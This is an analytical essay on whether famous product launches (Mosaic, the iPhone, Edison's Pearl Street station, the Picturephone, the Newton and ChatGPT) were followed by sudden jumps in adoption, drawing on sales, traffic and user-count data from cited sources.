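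Backbone traffic suggests a bigger break. On Wiggins's charts, web traffic is barely visible in January and February 1993, rises clearly in March, just after the first test version of Mosaic, and then roughly doubles every month until June. If Treese's figure is right, traffic grew as much in 1993 as it would have in three and a half years at tenfold growth a year, which put the web about two and a half years ahead of that trend. However, the tenfold rate comes from CERN's server, because the charts begin in January 1993 and the web had almost no American traffic before then. *WAN TCP growth trends*, a study of one site's connections to the wider internet, found web traffic growing by a factor of 300 a year over two years, so very fast early growth also appeared outside the NSFNET figures.

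The faster growth didn't last. Sanders found that by the autumn of 1994 web traffic was doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year, slightly below CERN's old rate. That fits a one-off gain better than a permanent increase in the growth rate.

Mosaic probably sped up the web's growth for a while. Depending on the measure, the gain was between a few months and two and a half years of growth, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The web was already growing so fast that a delay of a year or two would have changed its early history but would not have kept it small for long.

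### Other causes in the same months

Even this gain may not be entirely due to Mosaic, because other events in early 1993 could also have contributed. In February the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge licence fees for Gopher. In March a reinterpretation of the internet's rules opened it to commercial use. On 30 April CERN's directors declared that anyone could use the web's technology for free.

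Cailliau, Berners-Lee's closest colleague, wrote in W3C's chronology that the Gopher fee drove many volunteers and employees to the web. He was well informed but hardly neutral. Gopher's users do not seem to have left. Its share of backbone traffic more than doubled in the year to June 1994 while total traffic roughly doubled, so Gopher traffic grew more than fourfold. Some of that traffic came from people reading Gopher documents in Mosaic, which makes Gopher look healthier than it was. The fee could still have deterred programmers and institutions deciding which system to build on. Sanders found that Gopher grew roughly linearly while the web grew exponentially, as one would expect if Gopher kept its readers but lost its developers.

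CERN's declaration came too late to explain the rise in March, and the monthly doubling on Wiggins's charts continued at about the same pace afterward. The declaration may have mattered more in the long run. A university choosing between Gopher and the web in May 1993 knew it might have to pay for Gopher but not for the web, and a company could build a product on the web without asking for a licence. Such decisions would take months to affect traffic.

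The Windows and Macintosh versions of Mosaic did not produce a visible jump in the web's growth. If easy installation on ordinary computers had been the main cause of the boom, growth should have accelerated after September 1993. Gray's site count doubled about every 2.7 months in the second half of that year and every 2.8 months in the first half of 1994. The web's share of backbone traffic rose more than fourfold in the first of those half-years and less than threefold in the second. Growth rates usually fall as a technology gets bigger, so the new versions may still have helped to keep the web's growth rate up.

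More readers also gave people a reason to put up sites, and more sites attracted readers, a network effect that would have magnified any early push. The order of events favours Mosaic and the Gopher fee as causes of the March rise, but both date from February, so their effects can't be separated using monthly traffic totals.

### From browser to households and shops

Public attention to the web came later than the growth in its traffic. *The New York Times* devoted a page and a half of its business section to the web and Mosaic in December 1993, ten months after the browser's first test version. Even then, only a small circle of insiders knew about the web, according to *Success story*, an account by Stajano, a researcher in Cambridge, England. A year later it was the most fashionable subject in popular computing magazines, but some large companies waited another year before risking much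 on it.

In March 1994, 13 months after the first test version of Mosaic, Andreessen and several colleagues left NCSA and founded Mosaic Communications, later Netscape, to sell browsers. Other firms had announced "Internet in a box", a product meant to bring the web into homes, that January. But CERN's records up to that summer show little sign of a wave of home users. Berners-Lee found that the ratio of weekend to weekday use of CERN's server had stayed remarkably steady, and home browsing would presumably have increased the weekend share.

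Businesses joined the web gradually, then in large numbers. Addresses ending in .com, which companies use, made up 1.5% of Gray's sites in June 1993, or about two of the 130. Their share rose to 18% at the end of 1994, 31% in June 1995 and 50%, or some 50,000 sites, in January 1996. A company with a .com address did not necessarily sell anything on its site. In August 1996, three and a half years after Mosaic's first test version, Berners-Lee said that a Netscape system for keeping communications confidential was well established. For payments, there was still only a growing collection of competing protocols and research ideas.

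The Economist's *Happy birthday world wide web* reports that about a quarter of Americans were using the web within seven years of the first pages in 1991, while electricity took 46 years to reach the same share. The web therefore reached that level around 1998, five years after Mosaic. The comparison makes the web's growth look more impressive than it was, because electricity companies had to wire each house first, while the web's early users already had telephone lines and, in many cases, computers.

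## The iPhone, 2007

Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it in the United States on 29 June. Smartphones, which are mobile phones that can run programs and use the internet, were already a large business, whereas the web had been tiny when Mosaic came out. Gartner (2009) counted 122 million smartphone sales in 2007, of which only 3.3 million were iPhones. Any sudden effect of the launch on uptake should therefore show up as a change in an existing market.

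### Touch screens before Apple

*Multi-Touch Systems that I Have Known and Loved* (Buxton, 2007) traces the touch screen back to 1965, when E.A. Johnson of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment described one that used capacitive sensing, the electrical method most phones use today. British air traffic controllers had such screens by the late 1960s.

The early screens could follow only one finger. Multi-touch, the sensing of several fingers at once, arrived in the early 1980s, as did the pinching gesture that iPhone owners use to zoom. Bob Boie of Bell Labs had a transparent multi-touch screen working in 1984, the year of the first Macintosh. Buxton's group at the University of Toronto was building a multi-touch tablet at the time. When Buxton saw Boie's faster screen, he stopped working on hardware because he wrongly expected to get access to Boie's soon.

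The first touch-screen phone was IBM's Simon, which the American phone company BellSouth began selling in August 1994. It could send faxes and email, and users operated it by touching on-screen buttons. It weighed half a kilogram, ran for about an hour on a nickel-cadmium battery and cost $899 with a two-year contract. BellSouth sold about 50,000 in six months and then stopped selling it. Owners could install extra programs, but outside developers produced only one, which cost $2,999 for the office computer and $299 for each phone.

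Other firms dealt with Simon's faults over the next decade. Lithium-ion batteries, which Sony had begun selling in 1991, stored much more energy for their weight. Digital networks replaced analogue ones, and third-generation (3G) networks later made it practical to load web pages on a phone. Nokia's 9000 Communicator of 1996 combined a digital phone with a small computer and weighed 397 grams. Palm moved into phones from handheld organizers, a market that Apple had entered in 1993 with the Newton. Research In Motion (RIM), a Canadian company, built the BlackBerry around email and a small keyboard. In 2004 the Swedish firm Neonode shipped a phone controlled partly by finger swipes across the screen. Apple's opponents later cited this phone to challenge Apple's patent on swiping to unlock.

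Apple bought much of its expertise in multi-touch. John Elias and Wayne Westerman of the University of Delaware had founded FingerWorks in 1998 to turn Westerman's doctoral research into products. Buxton's *iGesture Pad* describes one of these products, a touchpad that sold for $179 in 2003. Apple acquired FingerWorks in early 2005, and both founders went to work for Apple.

### What was new, and what was missing

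Apple's contribution was to combine these parts in a phone that people enjoyed using. Buxton praises its industrial design and very smooth interaction, and he thinks pinching worked especially well on web pages. He also notes that the first iPhone made little use of multi-touch. For about a year, an owner could not hold down the shift key with one finger and type a capital letter with another. He thinks a product seldom succeeds because of a single new technology, and that an invention usually takes 20 to 30 years to catch on. The mouse took 30 years, and the iPhone came 23 years after Boie's screen.

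The first model had serious drawbacks. It cost $499 or $599, although Apple cut the price of the $599 version by $200 within ten weeks. It could not use 3G networks, which some rival phones already did. Owners could open web pages designed to look like programs, but Apple gave them no way to install other companies' software. Apple also relied on a single phone company in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and France (Apple, 2007).

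Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, mocked the iPhone's price and missing keyboard. In April 2007 he said it had no chance of a significant market share, and he was thinking of 2 or 3% of all mobile phones. People still quote the prediction as a blunder. In the last quarter of 2008, smartphones made up 12% of mobile phones sold and iPhones made up 10.7% of smartphones, so the iPhone's share of all mobile phones was 1.3%. The same calculation with figures from Gartner (2014) gives about 8% for 2013. Ballmer was right about the first model and the first year and a half after its launch, but badly wrong about the next five years.

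Buxton, who also worked for Microsoft, lists drawbacks of any phone that depends on touch. A finger covers what it is pointing at, the owner usually needs both hands and both eyes, and bright sunlight can make the screen unreadable. These drawbacks were real and still are, but buyers cared more about having the whole front of the phone as a screen.

### The first ten quarters

Apple's *Revised Quarterly Income Statement Information*, which the company filed with the American financial regulator, gives sales for every quarter from the launch:

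| Quarter | iPhones sold | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Apr–June 2007 (two days) | 270,000 | First iPhone |
| July–Sept 2007 | 1,119,000 | First iPhone |
| Oct–Dec 2007 | 2,315,000 | First iPhone |
| Jan–Mar 2008 | 1,703,000 | First iPhone |
| Apr–June 2008 | 717,000 | First iPhone |
| July–Sept 2008 | 6,892,000 | iPhone 3G |
| Oct–Dec 2008 | 4,363,000 | iPhone 3G |
| Jan–Mar 2009 | 3,793,000 | iPhone 3G |
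| Apr–June 2009 | 5,208,000 | iPhone 3GS, from 19 June |
| July–Sept 2009 | 7,367,000 | iPhone 3GS |

The launch met Apple's own expectations. According to Apple (2007), Steve Jobs, the chief executive, had hoped to sell the millionth iPhone by the end of the first full quarter, and the company sold almost 1.4 million. Sales then peaked at Christmas and fell for two quarters. In January 2008 Tim Cook, the chief operating officer, was still confident of selling 10 million that year, as Computerworld reported. Apple sold 2.4 million in the first half. By spring, some customers were probably waiting for a new model, but at that pace Apple would have sold only about half its goal. It sold 13.7 million in 2008, more than four-fifths of them after June.

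iPhone sales rose 626% between the June quarter of 2008 and the same quarter of 2009, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports $1.23 Billion Profit for Q3 2009, Best Non-Holiday Quarter Ever* (2009). The increase was so large because sales in the 2008 quarter had been very low. Compared with the first three months of 2009, sales rose 37%.

### July 2008: the 3G and the App Store

Apple changed several things at once in July 2008. The iPhone 3G could use the faster networks and cost $199 with a two-year contract, half as much as the old model. During the summer, Apple signed up phone companies in more than 70 countries (Apple, 2008). The App Store, where owners could download programs from outside developers, opened the day before the new phone went on sale. After the first weekend, Apple (2008) announced that it had sold a million phones and that the App Store had reached 10 million downloads.

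The price cut did not save American customers money overall. They paid $200 less in the shop, but the phone company AT&T raised its monthly data charge by $10, which added $240 over the contract. If price drove the surge in the United States, people were responding to the price in the shop. Apple cut the price of the older model again in June 2009, to $99, and told analysts that total unit sales had seen a "significant acceleration". It would not say how many of the cheaper phones it had sold, though, and 5G Technology World notes that the new 3GS was selling out in the same weeks.

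The surge of 2008 was also smaller than it appears in Apple's figures. Apple counts the phones it ships to phone companies and shops, while Gartner estimates the number sold to customers. Gartner estimated that about two million of the 6.9 million iPhones Apple shipped that summer were still unsold at the end of the quarter, so customers bought perhaps 4.9 million. They bought another 4.1 million in the next quarter, a much smaller drop than in Apple's count. Jobs had boasted that Apple outsold RIM that summer, but Fortune (2008) reported that Gartner still ranked RIM second and Apple third.

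The App Store probably contributed little to the surge. Downloads passed 500 million by January 2009, according to 148Apps' *Apple Posts Q1 2009 Results*, and reached 1.5 billion within a year of the store's opening. But iPhone sales fell between July 2008 and the following March, even as the number of apps grew from a few to many more. The better network, the lower shop price and the new countries fit the sales pattern better, because all three were in place from the summer. This is a poor test, though, because there was a recession that winter. Apps may also have mattered more later, by giving owners a reason to stay with Apple when they replaced their phones.

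### When the whole market took off

Gartner's estimates put the iPhone beside its rivals, in millions of phones sold to users:

| | 2007 | 2008 | Oct–Dec 2007 | Oct–Dec 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 122.3 | 139.3 | 36.8 | 38.1 |
| Nokia | 60.5 | 60.9 | 18.7 | 15.6 |
| BlackBerry | 11.8 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| iPhone | 3.3 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Others | 46.8 | 43.8 | 12.1 | 11.1 |

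The smartphone market grew 13.9% in 2008, the first full calendar year after the iPhone's launch, and BlackBerry contributed more to that growth than Apple did. By the last quarter, growth had dropped to 3.7%, which Gartner called the market's lowest rate. Gartner's analyst blamed a shortage of compelling new phones and the recession, which made data plans unaffordable for most consumers.

The rapid growth came after 2009. Smartphone sales rose 23% that year according to Gartner and 15% according to IDC (Fortune, 2010). Gartner's rate implies sales of about 171 million. In 2011 manufacturers shipped 488 million, as estimated by the research firm Canalys and cited in eWeek's *Pew*. Gartner and Canalys count differently, but growth from 2009 to 2011 must have averaged roughly 69% a year. In 2013 people bought 968 million smartphones, which outsold simpler phones for the first time.

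Part of this acceleration is only what one would expect. The uptake of a successful product usually follows an S-shaped curve, and the middle of an S is steep even if nothing new happens. One way to allow for this is to look at the ratio of smartphones to other phones. If $s$ is the smartphone's share of all mobile phones sold, then on the standard S-curve, the logistic,

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = A e^{kt}$$

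and the ratio on the left multiplies by the same factor every year. Gartner gives $s$ as 11% at the end of 2007, 12% at the end of 2008 and 57.6% at the end of 2013. The ratio therefore rose by about 10% in the year of the 3G and the App Store, and by an average of 58% a year over the following five. (The first two shares are rounded, so the 10% could really be as much as 22%.)

Smartphone sales broke from their earlier trend after 2008, most likely in 2010. Neither the first iPhone nor the iPhone 3G produced a visible jump in total sales. The date is somewhat uncertain because the break might have come a year earlier without the recession.

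### Android and the copying of the iPhone

Any manufacturer can put Google's Android operating system on its phones without paying for a licence. The first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1, went on sale in October 2008. Gartner's figures imply sales of about 640,000 Android phones that quarter, fewer than the iPhone's sales in its first full quarter. But by May 2011, 35% of American smartphone owners had an Android phone and 24% had an iPhone, according to Datamation's *35% of U.S. Adults Use Smartphones* (2011). In 2013 Samsung, which mostly used Android, sold 300 million smartphones and Apple sold 151 million.

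Between 2008 and 2013, annual smartphone sales rose by about 829 million, and iPhones made up 17% of the increase. Competitors contributed more to the growth than Apple did because they offered phones at prices and in places that Apple did not.

But many of those firms were selling something that looked and worked like an iPhone. Gartner credited touch interfaces for part of Samsung's and HTC's gains in 2008. In its third-quarter report, reposted by MacDailyNews (2008), Gartner said Nokia could not benefit from the demand because it had no touch-screen smartphone on the market. Simon and the Neonode had gone on sale years earlier, but large manufacturers had not followed them. Like Wilbur Wright's flights at Le Mans, the iPhone showed other manufacturers a design worth copying. Somebody would probably have made a popular multi-touch phone within a few years anyway. The component maker Synaptics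 had helped develop a concept for one in 2006.

### Half of American adults

American surveys of smartphone ownership began too late to show whether its growth sped up in 2007 or 2008. Pew Research Center first measured smartphone ownership separately in May 2011, in *Smartphone Adoption and Usage*. Many people were unsure what their phone could do, so Pew counted as an owner anyone who either called their phone a smartphone or named a smartphone operating system as the one it used.

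| Survey | Adults with a smartphone | Phone owners with Android | With an iPhone | With a BlackBerry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Feb 2012 | 46% | 20% | 19% | 6% |
| Apr–May 2013 | 56% | | | |

If ownership grew steadily between the last two surveys, half of American adults had a smartphone by about August 2012, though most of them owned something other than an iPhone. This was roughly five years after the iPhone went on sale and 18 years after Simon did.

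### Networks, apps and the fall of the old leaders

In December 2009, Ericsson, which builds mobile networks, measured more data than voice traffic worldwide for the first time. Only about one in seven mobile phones sold that year was a smartphone, but one owner browsing the web could use far more capacity than someone who only made calls. Laptops with mobile modems also produced a lot of the traffic, so the iPhone was only one cause.

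The app business grew quickly in volume, from one outside program on Simon to 1.5 billion downloads in the App Store's first year. But downloads are a poor measure of jobs or income, and companies that used phones to change other industries took longer to appear. Uber's car service and the photo-sharing app Instagram both opened to the public in 2010, three years after the first iPhone.

Nokia's trouble began soon after the iPhone 3G came out. In the third quarter of 2008, sales of phones with Symbian, the operating system Nokia used, fell for the first time, by 12%. Symbian's share of the smartphone market dropped from 62% to 47% in the year to the end of 2008. Nokia was still the largest smartphone maker, and it didn't agree to sell its phone business to Microsoft until September 2013.

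BlackBerry seemed to be thriving for much longer. Its sales almost doubled in 2008, and in May 2011, nearly four years after the iPhone's launch, as many Americans had a BlackBerry as an iPhone. Nine months later iPhone owners outnumbered BlackBerry owners by three to one. The company announced in September 2016 that it would stop making its own phones.

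## Famous launches that were followed by slow uptake or none

People remember Le Mans, Mosaic and the iPhone because of what followed them. Many other launches impressed the public but did not lead to wide use, and most of those are now obscure. A list of famous launches therefore overrepresents successes and cannot show how often a launch brings rapid uptake.

Some invented numbers show how large this selection problem can be. Let $p$ be the share of all launches that succeed, and suppose people remember a fraction $s$ of the successes and a fraction $f$ of the failures. The share of successes among the launches they remember is then

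$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If 50 of 1,000 launches succeed, the success rate is 5%. But if people remember 40 of those successes and only 19 of the 950 failures, about two-thirds of the launches they remember are successes.

People operated pen computers by writing on the screen. The first generation failed outside specialized markets, and about a billion dollars of investment was lost, according to the Computer History Museum. Few people today have heard of early models such as the Linus Write-Top or the EO Personal Communicator.

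Pearl Street, the Picturephone and the Newton are also well known, so they can't tell us how often launches succeed. But they show what can hold a technology back after a widely noticed launch.

### Edison's Pearl Street station, 1882

Thomas Edison had a practical light bulb by October 1879. By the summer of 1880 his factory was making a thousand bulbs a day, but there was nobody to buy them yet, according to American Heritage. The bulbs were useless without electricity, so Edison had to build a system to supply it.

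Edison's Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan, the first commercial central power station in the United States, began service on 4 September 1882. Sulzberger, in *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*, explains that Edison wanted a dense district and understood the value of impressing the bankers and newspapers there. *The New York Times* was one of his first customers. Its staff unanimously preferred the new lamps to gas, but the paper printed the story under "Miscellaneous City News".

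The station could supply 7,200 lamps and started with about 400. Sulzberger puts the number of customers on the first day at about 85, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* gives 59 after a month. Within a year there were 513 customers with about 10,000 lamps. According to the Thomas Edison Papers, the district reportedly had about 18,000 gas jets when Edison surveyed it in 1880. Electric light had therefore gained a large share of the local market in a year. It helped that the company charged nothing for current until early 1883, and nothing for the connection if a customer decided against the light after trying it.

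Uptake was therefore quick where electricity was available, but the station covered only about a square mile. Its low-voltage direct current lost too much power in the wires to travel far, so each new neighbourhood needed its own station and a lot of expensive copper. From the mid-1880s, rival systems used alternating current, which transformers could raise to a high voltage to send it long distances. Even so, only about 8% of American homes used electricity in 1907, 25 years after Pearl Street opened.

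| Year | Homes with electricity | Factory machine power from electric motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | | under 1% |
| 1899 | 3% | 5% |
| 1909 | | 25% |
| 1919–20 | 35% | 53% |
| 1929 | 68% | 78% |
| 1939–40 | 79% | 86% |

The factory column comes from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The home figure for 1899 comes from David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the figures for 1920 and 1929 from Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, and the figure for 1940 from the Census Bureau. Shmoop is a study guide, so its figures are less reliable.

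Electric motors began to supply more than half of factory power around 1918, about 36 years after Pearl Street opened, without a sudden acceleration in any decade. The ratio of electric to other factory power, the measure used above for smartphones, rose by about 34% a year in the 1890s, 20% in the next decade and 13% in the one after. For smartphones, the ratio rose by 58% a year between 2008 and 2013.

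Even these shares overstate the success of Edison's central stations. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, often with a steam engine. Purchased electricity therefore supplied only about 9% of factory machine power that year, and about 30% in 1919.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt

The economic historian Paul David compared computers to dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos could be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics". *The Dynamo and the Computer* made the comparison famous. In his account, factories had to be reorganized around electricity before it could make them much more productive, and reorganizing took decades. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer,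 and ChatGPT* extended the comparison to AI, where business use is the obvious thing to watch.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) details the reorganization. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

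At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, so one department could run while another stood idle. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

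The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move through the space where the shafts had been. Factories also became cleaner and better lit. In 1901 the engineer F.B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Some of the evidence comes from firms that sold electrical equipment, but factory managers also reported that the power savings were the least of the benefits.

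Owners had good reasons to wait. Few would scrap equipment that still worked, and motors were easiest to adopt in new factories. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take motors, and electricity companies had to make power cheap and widely available. Individual motors became the usual method only after the First World War, and some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s.

American productivity then rose as David's account predicts. According to Devine, manufacturing output per hour worked grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the surge of the 1920s to a new kind of dynamo-based factory that saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

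Later researchers have challenged the causal part of this story. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity boost from electrification. The other countries may not have electrified far enough, since by the mid-1930s they used only as much electricity per worker as America had in 1920, when its surge was just beginning. But Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries in the early 1930s and found at best a moderate link between electricity use and output per worker.

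The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thinks America's tolerance for creative destruction may explain the 1920s better than any particular technology. David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends his earlier comparison of electrification and computerization against critics who saw little in common between them.

The long delay is well documented, whatever caused the surge that followed. Pearl Street attracted investors and proved that a central station worked, but it could not supply the wires, redesigned tools and new buildings that most users needed.

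### AT&T's Picturephone, 1970

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, wanted a second business as large as voice calls. *The Genesis of the Picturephone*, from the NYU Poly Archives, explains that nearly everyone who might want a telephone already had one. The company first put video telephones in public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington in the 1960s. Flashbak reports that a three-minute call cost $16 to $27 and that people made 71 calls in the first six months.

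AT&T then developed a set for offices and homes. In February 1969 it began a six-month trial of forty sets between the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer. The Telephone Museum's *On This Day in Telephone History February 3rd 1969* calls the trial successful. But both offices had sets and belonged to the same firm, so the trial could not show whether customers elsewhere would find anyone to call.

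The commercial service opened in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970 with eight companies as customers. It was supposed to open in New York too, but the network there wasn't good enough. TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020) gives the price as $150 for installation and $160 a month, which included 30 minutes of calls. A customer who used all 30 minutes paid $5.33 a minute, the same as the booths' cheapest rate. AT&T had already seen how few people would pay that much at the booths, although the booths were also less convenient than a set on a customer's own desk.

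| Date | Forecast subscribers | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | | 38 sets in Pittsburgh |
| Mid-1971 | | 33 sets in Pittsburgh |
| Early 1973 | | 453 subscribers, the peak |
| July 1974 | | 5 sets in Pittsburgh, hundreds nationwide |
| 1975 | 100,000 | |
| 1980 | 1,000,000 | |
| Mid-1980s | 3,000,000 | |

The forecasts and the figure for 1971 come from Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, and those for 1974 from BizTech (2017). The opening total and the peak are less certain because they come from an anonymous site, Museum of the Fallen. If the peak is right, it was less than 0.5% of the forecast for 1975. BizTech also cites an estimate that AT&T spent $500 million on research and development between 1966 and 1973. AT&T's own historian called the videophone "the most famous failure in the history of the Bell system".

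Flashbak, drawing on a *New York Times* article of 2000, lists three explanations: the price was too high, both people on a call needed a set, and it wasn't clear that people wanted to be seen. The need for two sets made the other problems worse. The first customers could see at most 37 other sets, while an ordinary telephone reached almost everyone. The service had no long-distance calls at first, so opening it in a second city did little for subscribers in Pittsburgh. Each set also needed an amplifier every mile and three pairs of wires instead of the one pair a telephone used, so it was expensive to add enough customers to make the service useful.

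AT&T tried again in 1992 with a colour videophone that used one ordinary phone line instead of special wiring. It cost $1,499, which AT&T soon cut by $500, and the picture was poor. Buyers still had to find other people who owned one. Digital Trends reports that AT&T gave up by 1995.

Video calling spread after the mid-2000s, first on home computers with broadband and then on smartphones. By 2020, according to TechSpot, millions of people used it every day. They had mostly bought their phones and computers for other reasons, so the person being called usually had the equipment already, and another call cost little or nothing. This wide use suggests that reluctance to be seen was not the main obstacle earlier, though people in 1970 may have felt differently.

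### Apple's Newton, 1993

Apple launched the Newton MessagePad, a $699 hand-held computer with a pen, at a trade show in Boston in August 1993. It kept contacts and calendars, but Apple's advertising focused on its ability to turn handwriting into typed text. Pen-Based Computing's *Apple Delivers the Newton* (1993) reported that Apple sold its stock of 4,000 in the first two days, and repeated rumours of faults in the power supply and the operating system.

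Apple sold only 50,000 Newtons in the four months after the August 1993 launch, although its chief executive, John Sculley, had promised a source of revenue on the scale of the Macintosh. The handwriting recognition often failed, and the comic strip *Doonesbury* mocked it for a week. AppleInsider's *Newton's August 1993 launch set the stage* (2023) reports that journalists in one London office all named a backlight, which the screen lacked, as the improvement they wanted. Cult of Mac also faults the high price and limited choice of software.

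The Newton's handwriting recognition improved over the next five years, and MacSurfer argues that the early trouble slowed the product but did not by itself cause its failure. But its reputation had already suffered, and Apple dropped it in 1998. Jeff Hawkins's rival PalmPilot, released in 1996, solved the problem more easily by having owners write in simplified letters that it could read reliably. In 1993 it was therefore far too early for an organizer that depended on reading ordinary handwriting, but not for hand-held organizers in general.

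Fourteen years later, Apple released the iPhone, which avoided most of the Newton's faults. It had a bright screen, and people typed on it with their fingers, so it did not need to read handwriting. The Newton's $699 price was about $1,000 in 2007 money, well above the iPhone's, although the iPhone also required a phone contract. Software was still in short supply until the App Store opened a year later. But the iPhone was also a telephone, so it replaced something most buyers already carried, whereas the Newton was an extra device.

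### What an observer could have measured on launch day

Sales in the first few days would not have helped much in predicting whether a product would catch on. The Newton sold about 2,000 a day at the trade show, where stock ran out, and roughly 400 a day over the following months, a fivefold drop. iPhone sales fell elevenfold by Apple's figures, from 135,000 a day in the first two days to about 12,000 a day in the next quarter. Slow sales over the first year would not have shown that a product had failed either, since sales of new products often take years to rise sharply.

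An observer could have learned more by trying the main feature and asking what else had to be in place before it was useful:

| Launch | Did the main feature work? | What else did a user need? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Street | Yes | A station and wires nearby, mostly unbuilt | Free at first |
| Picturephone | Yes | Special lines and other subscribers, both scarce | $150, then $160 a month |
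| Newton | Unreliably | Little | $699 |
| Mosaic | Yes | A computer on the internet, which millions had | Free for non-commercial use |
| iPhone | Yes | A mobile network, already built | $499 or $599, plus a contract |

These problems were knowable at launch. Anyone who tried a Newton for a few minutes would have noticed the handwriting problem, and AT&T knew how many wires a Picturephone needed and how rarely people had used the booths.

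Choosing these questions is easier with hindsight, however. In 2007 a sceptic such as Steve Ballmer could have filled in the iPhone's row with its drawbacks. AT&T had better information about the Picturephone than any outsider and still forecast 100,000 subscribers. On launch day, it was hardest to judge how long a known shortcoming would last. Apple added support for a faster network and third-party apps within about a year, while Picturephone users would have had to wait more than three decades for other people to own the equipment.

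## ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. Anyone who opened a free account could type a question or request and get an answer in ordinary prose. By then OpenAI had been offering similar programs to software developers for more than two years. As with the iPhone, most of the parts existed before the public noticed them. But people could use ChatGPT without buying anything, which makes its growth hard to compare with that of earlier technologies.

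### From GPT-3 to a chat page

A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. In June 2020, OpenAI gave selected developers access to its model GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI was still mainly a research laboratory. An engineering manager who joined that October recalls in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that the company's product group was new at the time.

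GPT-3 wrote fluently, but it tended to continue a text instead of following instructions. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. Skilled users instead wrote the opening of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they wanted.

OpenAI reduced the problem by training its models on human feedback. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to give each answer a score $r$ that matched their preferences. The second model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B is

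$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Elo formula for chess in different units. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model to write answers that would score highly.

In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for developers. In the company's own tests, people preferred the answers of one such model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The GPT-3.5 models followed that year, and OpenAI trained one of them on conversations to make ChatGPT.

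Capability did not jump with the launch. Developers had been using close relatives of the ChatGPT model for months, and Google had announced a conversational model of its own, LaMDA, in 2021. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, some OpenAI employees thought that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. (That age fits GPT-3. The GPT-3.5 model was less than a year old.)

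### What OpenAI expected

ChatGPT removed the need to write code or learn the tricks of phrasing that GPT-3 had required. It also let people reply to an answer, so someone who got a dull paragraph could ask for a livelier one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this the main point of his short announcement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. Altman predicted that talking to computers would be "a big deal", but called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations.

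OpenAI almost did not release ChatGPT. Willison cites a Forbes report that the company shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes, "None of us were like, 'This is really useful.'" The company changed its mind in November, after the specialized tools failed to catch on among its own staff and the image generator Stable Diffusion set off a wave of new AI products.

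John Schulman, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, had expected it to gain a following but was surprised by how popular it became with the general public. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal suggested that the team had misjudged the response because they worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. OpenAI's researchers had seen the models improve gradually, while most of the public had never used anything like ChatGPT and encountered several years of progress at once.

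Free chatbots from well-known companies did not always become popular. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Meta also withdrew Galactica, another language model, after three days. These cases suggest that the quality of ChatGPT's answers mattered as well as the free online access, although ChatGPT also made things up, and two failures are limited evidence.

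### Counting the users

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate. The bank UBS based it on web-traffic data. The other early counts come from OpenAI or from people who had seen its figures:

| Date | Users | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million after five days | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million in the month | UBS estimate |
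| About the end of January 2023 | over 30 million | Two people who knew the figures |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 million a week | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | 800 million a week | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI |

Willison calls the 800 million monthly users, but OpenAI's figure was weekly.

Khaleej Times reported 30 million users and about five million visits a day. The insiders were better placed to know than UBS, so the lower number is probably more accurate. Even that was unusually high for a new product. Instagram had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

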